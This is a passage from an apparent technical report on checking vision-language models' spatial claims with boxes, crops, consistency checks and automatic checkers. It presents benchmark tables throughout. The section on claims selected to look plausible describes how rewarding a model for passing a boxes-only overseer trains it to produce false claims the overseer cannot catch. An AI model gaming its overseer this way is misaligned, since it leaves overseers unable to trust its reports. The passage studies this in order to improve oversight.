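| GPT-6.2 Astra | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 82.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 99.0 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.3 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98.4 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 49.2 |

When one of these models reports a support, it is nearly always right. The models more often miss a support than report a false one, so an overseer should doubt "only the table supports the tray" more than "the table supports the tray". The scores don't measure how well the models judged whether a contact was visible, and all the models were given the whole photograph.

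Asking a model again doesn't reliably reveal a support it missed. In one scene, a bowl rested partly on a plate and partly on the floor. GPT-6.2 Astra reported only the plate in all five trials, while GPT-6.2 Sol reported only the floor in all five. No model reported both supports in any of the 25 trials. The overseer might have noticed the problem by comparing these two models, but would have been wrong to accept either answer as complete.

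The required format can also rule out the correct answer. In a pile of Jenga blocks, eight blocks formed a loop, each resting partly on the next. The instructions didn't allow loops because the simulator had to place each supporting object before the object resting on it. All 25 answers left out at least one of the eight support relations.

Estimated 3D shapes and positions are not precise enough to replace this kind of judgement. Chopra and colleagues simulated gravity in 50 scenes reconstructed by a program called SAM 3D. After ten seconds, only 157 of the 373 supports the vision-language model had inferred were carrying weight. After their own system had adjusted the positions, 325 of them were.

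The mug's base is at row 488, so its calculated height above the floor is 1.5 − 0.235 × Z metres, where Z is its depth in metres. At 3.2 metres, a 3% error in depth is about 10 cm, which changes the calculated height by more than 2 cm, so the overseer could easily mistake a mug held just above the table for one standing on it.

### What a crop of the contact region can settle

The mug's own crop ends at its base, so the overseer needs a slightly larger one that includes some of the tabletop. A hand on the handle or a strip of background under the mug would count against the claim that the mug rests on the table. If the larger crop showed tabletop all around the base and a shadow meeting the base, the overseer could reasonably accept the claim. A mug held just above the table by a hidden rod could look the same, but this is rare.

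Even a good crop seldom shows the point of contact. In Dan's generated scenes, that point was out of sight in 55 of 60 touching pairs, mainly because solid objects hide the place where they meet. Claude Opus 5.5's only errors in these scenes were missed contacts. It never mistook separate objects for touching ones, even when they overlapped in the picture, so its "touching" answers were more reliable than its "not touching" answers. Once Dan supplied the distances between surfaces and numerical definitions of the relations, Opus and GPT-5.5 made no mistakes.

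A gap that runs directly away from the camera is invisible in any crop. *ESI-Bench* (2026) includes a test based on this for AI agents that can move around a simulated room. Two objects are either in contact or more than 5 cm apart, and the agent may start where separate objects seem to touch. An overseer with only one photograph can ask for a second taken from the side.

Resolution also limits what the crop shows. At 3.2 metres, each pixel covers about 4 mm, so a 2 mm gap under the mug might not be visible.

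Even a sharper picture would not always show what holds an object up. A shelf may seem to rest on the row of books beneath it while a bracket hidden inside the shelf carries all its weight. Glue is another problem, because a glued joint can pull as well as push. A force calculation like Zhang's excludes pulling, so it might imply that a glued object should have fallen, or that some other object nearby supports it.

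Vision-language models are poor at judging properties that the camera can't see. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on comparing objects. The models averaged 66.4% on questions that could be answered from the images. On questions about hidden properties, such as how full an opaque bottle is, they averaged 49.8%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. The tests didn't include glue or brackets, which are hidden in the same way.

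Shared supports may be the hardest case, because an object can touch something without putting any weight on it. If one leg of a heavy four-legged table is a millimetre short, the other three may carry all the weight. At 3 metres from the camera, a millimetre spans about a quarter of a pixel. Someone in the room could find the leg that carries no weight by trying to slide a sheet of paper under each one.

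## How often is a judge right who sees only the boxes?

Two boxes can't establish that the table supports the mug, but a judge who guessed from them might still be right more often than chance. In real rooms, a small box that overlaps the top of a table's box usually belongs to something standing on the table. Researchers have measured how well such regularities predict relations by training small neural networks on boxes alone. The network receives the coordinates of two boxes and a relation word, but no pixels, and must classify the relation as true or false, with no "undetermined" option.

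### Claims chosen to fool a guesser

Yang, Russakovsky and Deng (2019), in *SpatialSense*, made the test deliberately hard. They asked each crowd worker for either a true claim or a false one about a photograph. The worker clicked on two objects, typed their names and chose one of nine relation words. A program then guessed whether the claim was true, using only the names and the positions of the clicks. If it guessed correctly, the worker was told whether the names or the positions had given the answer away, and tried again. Only claims that the program got wrong went on to other workers, who checked them and drew the boxes.

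The dataset has 17,498 claims about 11,569 photographs. Each relation word has as many true claims as false ones, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Yang and colleagues' test set.

| Relation | Boxes alone | Names alone | People with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 76.0 | 63.2 | 95.7 |
| Right of | 74.7 | 54.1 | 93.2 |
| In | 70.7 | 54.4 | 95.0 |
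| Under | 67.9 | 70.3 | 94.1 |
| Behind | 66.9 | 62.0 | 96.3 |
| Left of | 66.3 | 51.7 | 88.8 |
| In front of | 63.1 | 55.1 | 95.8 |
| Next to | 62.0 | 56.8 | 94.5 |
| Above | 58.0 | 60.4 | 90.0 |
| All claims | 68.8 | 60.1 | 94.6 |

A judge with both names and boxes scored 71.1%. Errors made from names and errors made from boxes were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The names helped most with "under", where they raised the score from 67.9% to 77.2%. The figures for people come from majority votes, so a single person might do slightly worse.

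"On" probably comes first because it usually requires contact, so boxes that don't touch are good evidence against it. "Behind" and "in front of" probably score above 50% because objects lower in the image tend to be nearer.

The scores for "left" and "right" look low for relations that coordinates can settle, but the workers often used the reference object's own left and right, which was an easy way to fool the program. The eight-point gap between the two words must come from the particular examples or from chance, not from the geometry, since mirroring a picture turns one into the other.

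The workers had no definition of "above", so they could disagree about whether a book lying on a table is also above the table. An object higher in the picture isn't always higher in the room. Even people who saw the image got one in ten "above" claims wrong.

In 2019, Yang and colleagues tested five programs designed to recognise relations in photographs. The programs scored between 66.3% and 71.3%, so having the image barely helped them. Their errors overlapped with those of the boxes-only judge, which suggests that they too were mostly comparing positions. This is why *RelateAnything* warns that a score near 69% doesn't by itself show that a program has used the image.

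### How the choice of examples changes the score

Boxes look much more informative on datasets not designed to be hard. Yang and colleagues also trained judges to pick the right relation word out of nine, using true claims from *SpatialSense* and two older collections of labelled photographs, Visual Genome and VRD.

| Dataset | Right word from boxes alone (%) | Right word from names alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
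| Visual Genome | 65.3 | 76.0 |
| VRD | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| SpatialSense | 43.4 | 39.8 |

A judge that always answered "on" would score about as well on Visual Genome as the one that studied the boxes, because about 66% of the spatial relations in that collection are "on". The objects' names can predict the relation even better. When one of the objects is a table, something is on it in 89% of the relations. A judge that learned from such data would accept "the mug is on the table" almost automatically, and would never learn otherwise, because neither older collection contains false claims.

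Positions are biased too. In both older collections, the centres of the boxes nearly always show whether the label is "left" or "right", because the annotators rarely used any viewpoint other than the camera's. In *SpatialSense*, the box positions for the two words overlap heavily. Object names do little to distinguish the two words in any dataset. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) reports that a guesser that saw only the text was right 50.1% of the time on 1,224 left-right claims from another test, VSR.

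A judge trained on one collection may be less accurate on another. The boxes-only judge trained on Visual Genome picked the right word for 33.8% of the *SpatialSense* claims, about ten percentage points less than the judge trained on *SpatialSense*.

Picking a word also differs from checking a claim, because several words can be true at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, had two people review 30 questions whose recorded answer was "on". One reviewer thought another option was also correct in 19 of them, and the other reviewer thought so in 16. A judge who chose "above" for some of these questions would be marked wrong for a true answer.

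### Pairs of scenes one small move apart

*Rel3D*, the collection of virtual rooms that Goyal and colleagues used to study frames of reference, removes the bias from names. After one worker arranged two objects to make a statement true, another moved or turned one of them just far enough to make it false. Every statement therefore has a true scene and a nearly identical false one, so a judge who knows only the names scores exactly 50%. The collection has 9,990 scenes and 30 relations. In about a fifth of the false scenes, something looked unnatural after the move, such as a chair hanging in the air.

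Goyal and colleagues trained judges on three kinds of input. One contained only the flat boxes, and the other two contained exact 3D measurements of each object's position, size along three axes and orientation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for all relations together and for six of them.

| Relation | Boxes alone | 3D position and pose | The same, with front and top aligned | People |
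|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 relations | 74.14 | 81.24 | 85.03 | 94.25 |
| Right of, from the viewer's side | 93.5 | 98.7 | 96.5 | 98.3 |
| Behind, from the viewer's side | 94.5 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 96.1 |
| On | 84.5 | 88.8 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| On the object's own right | 51.7 | 56.7 | 80.8 | 95.8 |
| Faces away from | 51.3 | 81.8 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| Touching | 67.4 | 65.9 | 67.4 | 93.2 |

Adding exact depth, size and rotation raises accuracy from 74% to 81%. Most of this gain comes from relations that depend on which way something faces, where the boxes-only judge was close to guessing. Almost none comes from the viewer's left and right, since the boxes were already enough to judge those.

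Both 3D judges had the same information about where each object's front and top were, but the one that scored 85% got it in an easier form than the one that scored 81%. The lower-scoring judge got the object's rotation in the arbitrary axes of its computer model, plus a separate set of numbers linking those axes to the front and top, so it had to learn to combine the two. The other judge got the rotation of the front and top directly, and its score for the object's own right was 24 points higher. An overseer who asks for 3D data should therefore ask for facts such as "the person faces the camera" in a form that needs no further conversion.

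Shape explains part of the remaining nine-point gap between the best judge and people. Even the 3D judges treated every object as a solid block. One of their mistakes involved a ball under a television. The block around the television included the empty space below the screen, so the judge counted some positions there as not being under it. Blocks also didn't help with judging contact, as the score for "touching" was the same with the best 3D data as with flat boxes.

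The 3D judge had depths that the boxes-only judge never saw, so these numbers don't show that it reasons better. Goyal and colleagues call the comparison unfair. The 3D measurements also came from the virtual room, without error. An overseer would have to use estimates from a photograph, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

The boxes-only judge probably reached 94.5% on "behind" because the virtual rooms suited the floor rule. They had a single flat floor, and gravity held objects down unless a worker switched it off. The judge scored 66.9% on *SpatialSense*, where the photographs had steps, shelves and hillsides and the annotators were trying to fool a program.

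### What clearer definitions did

Wen and colleagues suspected that much of the difficulty in *SpatialSense* came from unclear relation words. They wrote a definition for each relation and relabelled 7,254 of the claims themselves. "Left" always meant the viewer's left, and "behind" meant further from the camera. "Above" required one object to be directly over the other without touching it. A picture on a wall no longer counted as "on" the wall.

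The boxes-only judge scored 64.9% on the original labels and 77.6% on the new ones, averaged over the nine relations. The next table compares it with RelatiViT, a program that Wen and colleagues trained to use the image.

| Relation | Boxes alone (%) | RelatiViT, with the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right of | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Left of | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Above | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Under | 76.5 | 79.7 |
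| On | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Behind | 71.3 | 78.1 |
| In | 71.0 | 75.4 |
| In front of | 71.0 | 79.8 |
| Next to | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Average | 77.6 | 80.0 |

"Left", "right" and "above" gained most, which fits the idea that the boxes already contained the answer and the labels had been inconsistent. "On" didn't gain at all. An overseer has a strong reason to make the model define its terms, because clearer wording improved the judge's score far more than the image did.

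But some of the improvement came from dropping hard cases. Wen and colleagues skipped "left" and "right" claims when the objects differed too much in depth or height, and "behind" and "in front of" claims when the objects lay in very different directions. An overseer can't skip claims on those grounds without seeing the picture, so 77.6% is probably too high for ordinary claims, even well-defined ones.

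RelatiViT was the first program to clearly beat the boxes-only judge on this kind of test. Wen and colleagues also showed why earlier programs had failed to. When they replaced each photograph with a random one but kept the boxes, DRNet, the best of the five programs from 2019, changed only 2.3% of its answers, so it was hardly using the photograph. RelatiViT changed 29.5%. GPT-4V, a leading vision-language model of the time, scored 68.3% although it had the image, the boxes and the definitions. These scores are now out of date, and today's strongest models are much better at interpreting photographs.

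### Newer results

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the boxes-only test on *SpatialSense* with a better judge, but several experiments come close.

In one *SEER* experiment, a separate program located the two objects and fixed geometric rules chose the relation. The rules were right on 45.8% of 876 questions from one collection and 44.4% of 617 from another. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small openly available vision-language model, scored 67.0% and 67.9% when given the image. Unlike the 2019 judges, the rules were not trained on examples, and the boxes contained errors, so a trained judge with better boxes might have done better.

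Liu and colleagues also tried a set of 400 examples whose correct answers came from the boxes. Geometric rules scored about 84% with boxes drawn by a vision-language model, and would have scored 100% with the original boxes. The result mainly reflects how they made the test, since any benchmark that takes its labels from boxes inflates the score of a judge who has boxes.

The same small model, given the full photographs, scored 67.7% on 1,860 *SpatialSense* claims that used six relation words. The boxes-only judge of 2019 averaged about 66% over those six words. The older judge had the advantage of training on similar claims, and we can't infer much about the strongest models from this comparison. But the claims are still hard for a model that a company might run cheaply as a checker.

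An AI overseer could also read positions as text. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) describes a system that gives a model a map of where objects are, and tests the system with and without the pictures. On multiple-choice questions, a text-only model with just the map scored 53.1%, and a vision-language model of the same size with both the map and the pictures scored 60.1%. A larger pair of models scored 55.6% and 68.0%. The maps sometimes listed objects that weren't there or missed some that were, and only the models with pictures could recover from these errors.

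Models can score almost as well from a question's wording alone as they do with the evidence. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8% with the images and 53.8% without any. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?* (2025) describes the same problem in earlier spatial tests, where a model can answer some questions from general knowledge. Anyone evaluating a boxes-only overseer should therefore also run it without the boxes, to see how much of its score depends on them.

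### What 68.8% is worth

A score from a test with equal numbers of true and false claims can mislead, because most claims from a good model are true. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and the judge is right 68.8% of the time on true and false claims alike. The judge flags about 69 of the false claims, but also 31.2% of the 900 true ones, or about 281. Only about 20% of the 350 flagged claims are false.

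In general, if a share p of claims is false and the judge's accuracy is a, then

share of flagged claims that are false = a × p / (a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p))

| Accuracy | Claims flagged out of 1,000 | Flagged claims that are false | Accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.8% (boxes alone, SpatialSense) | 350 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 93.5% (boxes alone, "right of", clear definitions) | 152 | 62% | 0.8% |
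| 94.6% (people with the image) | 143 | 66% | 0.6% |

Claims that the judge accepts are false about half as often as claims in general, and somebody who looked at 350 photographs would find twice as many errors among the flagged claims as in a random sample. But rejecting every flagged claim would discard four true claims for each false one. A judge who accepted everything would make 100 mistakes instead of 312.

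The better the model, the worse this gets. If only one claim in 50 is false, about 4% of flagged claims are false.

The assumption that the judge is equally accurate on true and false claims also matters. A judge that caught 50% of false claims and accepted 87.6% of true ones would also score 68.8% on a balanced test. If one claim in ten were false, 31% of its flags would be correct. With the same share of false claims, only 16% of flags would be correct for a judge that caught 87.6% of false claims and accepted 50% of true ones.

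Much also depends on whether the judge may abstain. At one extreme, a score of 68.8% could come from a judge that can determine the answer to 37.6% of the claims and guesses at random on the rest. If that judge could say "undetermined" instead of guessing, it would flag only 38 of the 1,000 claims, all of them false. Real judges are somewhere between this one and a judge that is equally unsure about every claim. The published scores don't show where, because the tests required an answer every time.

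### Claims selected to look plausible

These calculations all assume that the judge would do as well on the model's false claims as it did on the test set. It may do worse if those claims were selected for looking right.

*SpatialSense* gives some idea of the effect. Yang and colleagues built a comparison set in which workers freely suggested true claims and a program randomly generated false ones, which people then checked. On samples with the same number of claims for each relation, the boxes-only judge's accuracy fell from 71.3% on the comparison set to 65.2% on the claims that had fooled the guesser. The names-only judge's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 56.4%.

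These drops understate how far accuracy falls for a judge that isn't retrained on the new claims. Both judges had trained on claims from the set they were tested on, so they could have learned the workers' tricks. The program that screened the claims had no such training. It was wrong about every claim that passed the screening, because a claim passed only if the program misjudged it.

A model could put an overseer in the same position without any intent to deceive. Suppose a company trains the model by rewarding it whenever an overseer who sees only the boxes accepts a claim. The model learns to avoid false claims that the boxes contradict, because they get no reward, but not false claims that fit the boxes, because they are rewarded as much as true ones. A company would select for the same behavior if it released whichever version of the model had the fewest flagged claims.

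In the earlier example, if the overseer's accuracy on false claims fell from 68.8% to 50% and its accuracy on true claims stayed the same, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 20% to 15%. If every remaining false claim fitted the boxes, all 281 flags would be on true claims. The overseer would still flag about as many claims as before, so the change would be hard to notice from the number of flags.

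Yang and colleagues retrained their screening program from time to time so that the workers couldn't keep exploiting the same weakness. An overseer would need similar updates, which would require someone to check a fresh sample of the model's claims against the photographs.

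## Can a whole scene graph be checked relation by relation?

A model's description of a whole photograph usually contains many spatial claims. Researchers often write such a description as a scene graph, in which each object is a node with a name and a box, and each relation is an edge pointing from the subject to the reference object. The model's four claims about the example photograph form a scene graph with two edges from the ball to the person, one from the mug to the table and one from the table to the mug.

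In *Visual Genome* (2016), Krishna, Zhu and colleagues published a collection of scene graphs that much later research uses. They credited the idea of a scene graph to a 2015 paper by Johnson and colleagues. Crowd workers described about 42 regions of each picture in short phrases, such as "man jumping over a fire hydrant". Each phrase has its own small graph, and the scene graph for the whole picture is the union of these graphs. The collection has more than 100,000 pictures, with an average of 21 objects and 18 relations in each.

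An overseer can apply the rules for two boxes to each edge of the graph in turn, but the results are not independent. A picture with n objects has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of objects but only 4n box coordinates, so ten objects give 90 pairs and 40 coordinates. Each box belongs to 18 of the 90 pairs, so one misplaced box can make 18 results wrong. Adding boxes for other objects also doesn't supply the kinds of evidence that boxes lack, such as whether the ball touches the floor.

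### Why a missing edge is not a false one

The average image in Visual Genome has 420 ordered pairs of objects, and its 18 labeled relations cover at most 4% of them. Annotators leave out most true relations. They might record that a mug is on the table but not that a person is to the right of it. As *Haystack* (2023) points out, treating an unlabeled relation as false is only a guess.

For this reason, researchers usually score programs by recall among the top K predictions. The program ranks its edges by confidence, and K is typically 50 or 100:

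recall at K = (annotated edges found among the program's top K) / (all annotated edges)

In *Neural Motifs* (2017), a predicted edge counts as a match if both its boxes overlap the annotated boxes enough and all the labels agree. *Scene Graph Generation from Objects, Phrases and Region Captions* (2017) explains that recall is used because a score that also penalised wrong predictions would penalise true relations that nobody had labelled.

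The drawback of recall is that false edges barely lower it. Suppose annotators recorded five relations, and a program's top 50 edges include those five and 45 false ones. Its recall at 50 is 100%, although only 10% of those 50 edges are true.

*RelateAnything*, which presents a program for naming relations, shows how much this kind of scoring leaves out. On the PSG collection, a version of the program produced 39,516 edges. About 11% matched an annotation, and another 11% gave a different relation word for an annotated pair. The remaining 78% joined pairs that nobody had annotated in either direction. Many of those were probably false, since the program's calibrated confidence implied that only about 41% of all its edges were true.

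A better test needs relations that somebody has looked at and marked as absent. *Haystack* provides these. One set of RelateAnything's predictions had an average precision of 0.56 against these confirmed negatives, but only 0.035 when every unlabelled pair counted as false. (A score of 1 would mean that the program ranked every true relation above every false one.)

*RelWitness* (2026) instead has people judge the relations that annotators left out. They label each one supported, unsupported, ambiguous or not observable, and a relation counts as true only if at least two people choose "supported". An overseer could likewise split "undetermined" into ambiguous and not observable, because an ambiguous claim needs clearer wording and an unobservable one needs another view.

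### A lookup table that never sees the picture

A program can score well on scene graphs by learning what annotators usually write. The simplest such program is a lookup table that takes the names of two objects and returns the relation most often recorded between them. For a mug and a table, it would probably return "on" every time.

*RelateAnything* compares such a table with its own trained program on pairs that annotators labelled. The figures show the percentage of pairs for which the first choice matched the annotated word.

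| Collection | Lookup table, all edges | Trained program, all edges | Lookup table, average over relation words | Trained program, average over relation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG150 (from Visual Genome) | 68.4 | 57.7 | 18.9 | 35.1 |
| PSG | 50.9 | 43.3 | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| IndoorVG | 67.9 | 57.3 | 29.8 | 38.4 |

The table scores higher than the trained program when every edge counts equally, as in ordinary recall, but lower when every relation word counts equally. It does well on ordinary recall because a few common words make up most of the edges. According to *DSFlash* (2026), a program that got only the most common 5% of PSG's relation words right, about three of the 56, would have a recall of 52%.

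The comparison favours the table in one way, because it received the objects' correct names, which the trained program never sees. The program was also right on 7% to 13% of edges where the table was wrong, so the pixels did help. But an overseer shouldn't take high recall as a sign that a program would notice a mug in an unusual place.

Aiming for recall can make a program worse at judging truth. RelateAnything has a component that estimates whether two objects are related, which it learned from the pairs annotators chose to label. This component raised recall, but removing it made the program better at separating true claims from false ones for every directional relation in *SpatialSense*, the collection of claims chosen to fool a guesser. The program got worse on only two relations, both involving contact.

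### Rejecting what the boxes contradict

RelateAnything was trained on a dataset called RA-4M. A vision-language model proposed relations between numbered objects, and a simple program checked each proposal against the objects' boxes. The finished dataset has about 4.3 million relations in 474,000 pictures.

The checking program tests a relation only if the boxes can contradict it.

| Relation | Test it must pass | If it fails |
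|---|---|---|
| Contact, such as "on" or "wearing" | The boxes touch or overlap | Reject |
| Containment, such as "inside" | At least half of the subject's box is inside the other box | Reject |
| Closeness, such as "near" | Any gap is at most half the longer of the two boxes' diagonals | Reject |
| Left, right, above or below | The centres are in the stated order | Swap the objects, or reject if the phrase has no opposite |
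| In front of or behind | None | – |
| Looking at, and other actions that don't need contact | None | – |

The program rejected 11.3% of the proposals, most often because a contact relation joined two separate boxes. This is not the model's error rate, because the program rejected some proposals for other reasons, such as involving a body part, and false proposals could pass. For example, "person wearing tent" passes because the two boxes overlap.

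The program can't test in-front and behind relations, which are the largest group of spatial relations at 32.5%. Left and right make up 29%, closeness 14% and contact 13%. The paper also counts about 22% of the "looking at" and "watching" relations as impossible to verify because the two boxes are separate. Overlap wouldn't verify the rest either, since a person can look away from something their box overlaps.

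*RelateAnything* describes every rejection as correct unless a box is wrong. This claim is reasonable for contact if the boxes cover each object's full extent. It is too strong for closeness, because people could reasonably call two lamps "near" each other when the gap is slightly over the limit. The order of the centres is a fair test of left and right here, because the instructions defined them from the viewer's side.

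An overseer could run most of these tests without the image, but shouldn't swap the objects in a false claim as the program does. The program would change "the ball is left of the person" to "the person is left of the ball", which corrects the claim but hides the model's mistake. It would keep "the mug is on the table" because the boxes overlap, and it wouldn't check "the ball is behind the person".

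Nobody has yet checked a sample of RA-4M's relations against the pictures to find out how many are true. But box checks can reveal faults that the usual scores miss. In one development version of RelateAnything, about 11% of "wearing" predictions linked a person to an item whose box didn't touch theirs, 22 times the rate in the training data. Recall couldn't reveal this because annotators had never recorded those pairs. The author traced the fault to one part of the training method, and removing that part brought the rate to zero.

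### What happens when the program loses the image

In *RelateAnything*, the author also tested the trained program on blanked images with the boxes left in place. The program kept only 1% to 5% of its first choices for spatial relations and 21% to 28% for other relations, such as actions. The author interprets this to mean that the program gets geometry from the boxes and appearance from the pixels.

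That conclusion doesn't clearly follow. If the program took positions from the boxes, most of its spatial answers should have stayed correct with a blank image. But a blank image may be so unlike the training pictures that it disrupts the program's answers in general. In another test, replacing the photograph with a different one reduced the number of correct first choices by 44% to 68%, while removing the box geometry reduced it by 6% to 24%. The program seems to use both, but it relies more on the pixels.

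When this program was given only the pixels inside the union box, 75% to 92% of its first choices stayed the same, which suggests that the surroundings rarely affect its answers about PSG pictures. But unchanged answers aren't necessarily correct. Even with whole images, the program was right on only 62.5% of *SpatialSense* claims, compared with 68.8% for a judge given only the boxes.

The author is also cautious about such tests. A related measure of whether the program used the right visual evidence varied from 0.01 to 0.81 when only one training setting changed. The paper concludes that no claim of this kind, including its own, is safe if it rests on a single trained version.

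### Contradictions between edges

An overseer can check a whole scene graph for edges that contradict one another, which isn't possible with a single claim. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this approach for tasks where people can't tell whether a model's answers are correct. They found, for example, that a chess engine could give opposite evaluations of equivalent boards. They could tell that at least one evaluation was wrong without knowing which.

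The rules for spatial relations depend on the relation and its exact definition.

| A's relation to B | What follows about B and A | If A has it to B, and B to C, does A have it to C? |
|---|---|---|
| Left of, comparing centres in the picture | B is right of A | Yes |
| Behind, comparing the depths of the centres | B is in front of A | Yes |
| Wholly inside | B is not inside A | Yes |
| Touching | B touches A | Not always |
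| Resting on | B carries some of A's weight | Not always |
| On B's own left | Nothing | Not always |

Suppose the model claims that the ball is behind the person, the person is behind the table, and the table is behind the ball. None of these claims can be confirmed or ruled out from its two bounding boxes alone. But if "behind" compares the depths of the objects' centres, the three claims together would put the ball further away than itself, so at least one must be false.

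The definition matters because some cycles are possible. If "behind" means "partly hidden by", the four flaps of a closed cardboard box can each be behind the next, because each tucks under one neighbour and over the other. The eight Jenga blocks in the support tests also formed a real cycle.

Checking for cycles among claims about left and right in the picture adds nothing once each claim has been checked against the boxes. Column numbers already put the objects in one order, so claims that all agree with the boxes can't contradict one another. Checking for cycles is more useful for depth, which usually can't be determined from boxes.

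Suppose ten objects are at different depths, and the model says which is further away in each of the 45 pairs. If it gets one pair wrong, this creates a cycle only if another object lies between those two in depth. Nine of the 45 pairs have nothing between them, so by looking for cycles the overseer would catch a randomly placed mistake 80% of the time. Real mistakes would probably escape more often, because objects next to each other in depth are the hardest to compare.

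Sometimes the overseer can also tell which edge is false. If several objects lie between the two that the false edge connects, that edge forms a three-edge cycle with each of them, while each true edge belongs to at most one such cycle. If only one object lies between them, any of the three edges in the cycle could be the false one.

Most scene graphs have too few edges to be checked for cycles. Nine edges can link ten objects without forming a loop, and without a loop there can be no cycle. The instructions for writing RA-4M also prohibited the model from stating both a relation and its converse, so there would have been no such pairs to compare. An overseer would have to ask for the extra relations, and should do so in separate conversations, because a model that can see its first answer may simply rephrase it.

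Relations shown in two crops can also imply a third that no crop shows. If one union crop shows the person in front of a thin screen and another shows the screen in front of the ball, the ball is behind the person, provided the screen runs straight across the view.

### How often do models contradict themselves?

Liu and colleagues tested models exploring scanned rooms and compared their answers to linked questions. One question asked where an object was for a person standing at a second object and facing a third, and its partner swapped the second and third objects. The correct answers are mirror images. Commercial models broke this rule in 10% to 37% of cases, while random answers would break it in 75%. With an ideal route through the room, Claude Opus, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet broke fewer than 2.5% of all the consistency rules, which also covered distances. An overseer will therefore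 find few contradictions when a model has good evidence.

A claim can be true even if the model later contradicts it. In an experiment described in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), researchers put a true statement such as "F is in front of K" into the written reasoning of Molmo-7B-D, a small openly available model. The model then correctly answered 99.0% of questions that restated the relation, but only 17.1% of those that asked for the converse, such as "Is K behind F?" An overseer who rejected both answers whenever they conflicted would often discard a true one.

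Some earlier models trained to follow instructions rarely changed their yes-or-no answer when "right" replaced "left" in a claim, according to *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025). If a model agrees with both claims, the overseer can't use its answers to work out where the object is. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) point out in *Who Is Left of Whom?* that high accuracy on separate questions can hide this sort of problem. They adjusted models' internal representations of position, which improved both accuracy and consistency in most settings.

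Programs can also learn consistency rules from annotated graphs. *Visual Commonsense Driven Knowledge Refinements for Scene Graph Generation* (Neau, Baloch and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to remove implausible edges and add missing ones. Some of the rules are logical, such as the link between "above" and "below". Others limit how many subjects can share an object. No object in the training annotations had two riders, so the program treats one rider as a strict limit.

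Such a limit describes what is usual, so a correct graph of two children on one pony would break it. Neau and colleagues also call a model inconsistent if it predicts that one object is above another without inferring that the second is below the first. But a graph that leaves out the second relation is only incomplete. It would be contradictory if it also had the first object below the second.

### People round a table

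Four people, Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, sit round a table facing the centre. Ben is on Ann's left, Cat is on Ben's left, Dan is on Cat's left and Ann is on Dan's left. All four claims are true, but they form a cycle, so a program that treated "left" as left in the picture would report a contradiction.

The cycle is possible because each claim uses a different person's left. Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, explains that object-centred relations support neither transitive nor converse inferences. Converse inferences can fail with just two people, since two people standing side by side and facing opposite ways can each be on the other's left.

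Viewer-centred relations depend on a viewpoint as well as the two objects, and that viewpoint must stay the same throughout the chain. The overseer should record the frame and viewpoint of every edge, and look for "left" cycles only among viewer-centred edges with the same viewpoint. If the model's output doesn't include the frame and viewpoint, an apparent contradiction may only reflect a change of frame.

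### A mirrored scene

A graph can also pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Ten objects can be ordered by depth in more than 3.6 million ways. None of these orderings contains a cycle, so a check for cycles would accept all of them, though at most one is correct.

Mirroring does the same to left and right. Mirroring the example means subtracting every column number from 1000 and swapping the left and right edges of each box. The ball's box becomes [290, 610, 350, 670] and the person's becomes [400, 235, 550, 700]. The ball's box is now entirely to the left of the person's, so the boxes support the model's false claim that the ball is left of the person.

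The sizes, rows and overlaps of the boxes haven't changed, and every "left" claim that matches the new boxes is consistent with all the others. This could happen if software mirrored the photograph before the model received it.

A crop can reveal mirroring that the coordinates don't show. If the crops come from the mirrored picture, any writing in them will be backwards. If they come from the original photograph, the crop for the ball will show part of the table, or the space under it, instead of the ball.

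## How well do automatic checkers catch false spatial claims?

Several programs already do part of the overseer's job. They take a vision-language model's claim about where something is, gather evidence and decide whether to accept it. They have an advantage over the overseer because they can use the whole image. But researchers have mostly tested them on small or old models, which make more mistakes than today's best models.

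### Comparing an answer with a detector's boxes

Imran and Lee (2026), in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, built a checker that gets its boxes from a separate object detector, not from the model that made the claim. It works in five steps:

1. The vision-language model states where one object is in relation to another, for example "left".
2. The detector, GroundingDINO, draws a box around each object.
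3. A fixed rule measures the horizontal and vertical distances between the boxes' centres. The larger distance determines the rule's own answer: left, right, above or below.
4. The checker calculates four numbers: how well the two answers agree, how little the boxes overlap, how confident the detector is and how confident the model is.
5. A learned program made of many small decision trees turns these numbers into a probability that the model is correct.

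The agreement score is 0.2 if the two answers contradict each other. If they match, the score rises from 0.5 to 1 as the distance between the centres grows to 100 pixels. The checker lowers the score when the detector is unsure.

Imran and Lee trained the program on 705 items from VSR, a collection of photographs with true and false spatial statements, and tested it on 312 others. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1. The two models they checked, BLIP-2 and CLIP, are old and were right only about half the time.

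| Evidence used | AUROC for BLIP-2 | AUROC for CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the boxes only | 0.493 | 0.509 |
| The model's answers to reworded questions | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| All four numbers combined | 0.674 | 0.583 |

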